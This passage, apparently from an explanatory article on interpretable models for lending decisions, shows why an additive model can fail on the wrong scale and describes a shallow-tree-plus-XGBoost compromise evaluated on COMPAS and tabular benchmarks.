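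Some of the advantage of deep trees may also arise because the simple model is fitted on the wrong scale. Suppose young drivers make twice as many claims as others, and so do drivers of powerful cars. The four groups then make 1, 2, 2 and 4 claims, which a model cannot match by adding one contribution for age and one for car power. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and adding the two contributions works. A lender should therefore tune the simple model carefully and try a suitable scale before concluding that it needs the ensemble.

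Nemecek and colleagues also offer a compromise. They train a shallow tree and then a separate XGBoost model for the cases in each of its leaves. On the COMPAS data, this brought the accuracy very close to 68%, and across a benchmark of tabular data sets it never fell more than 2.8 points short of a well-tuned XGBoost model. The shallow tree's explanation is still valid whenever the leaf's XGBoost model agrees with it, which is in most cases. Otherwise, the person affected would get a reason that doesn't match the decision, and the lender would again have to explain a sum of trees.
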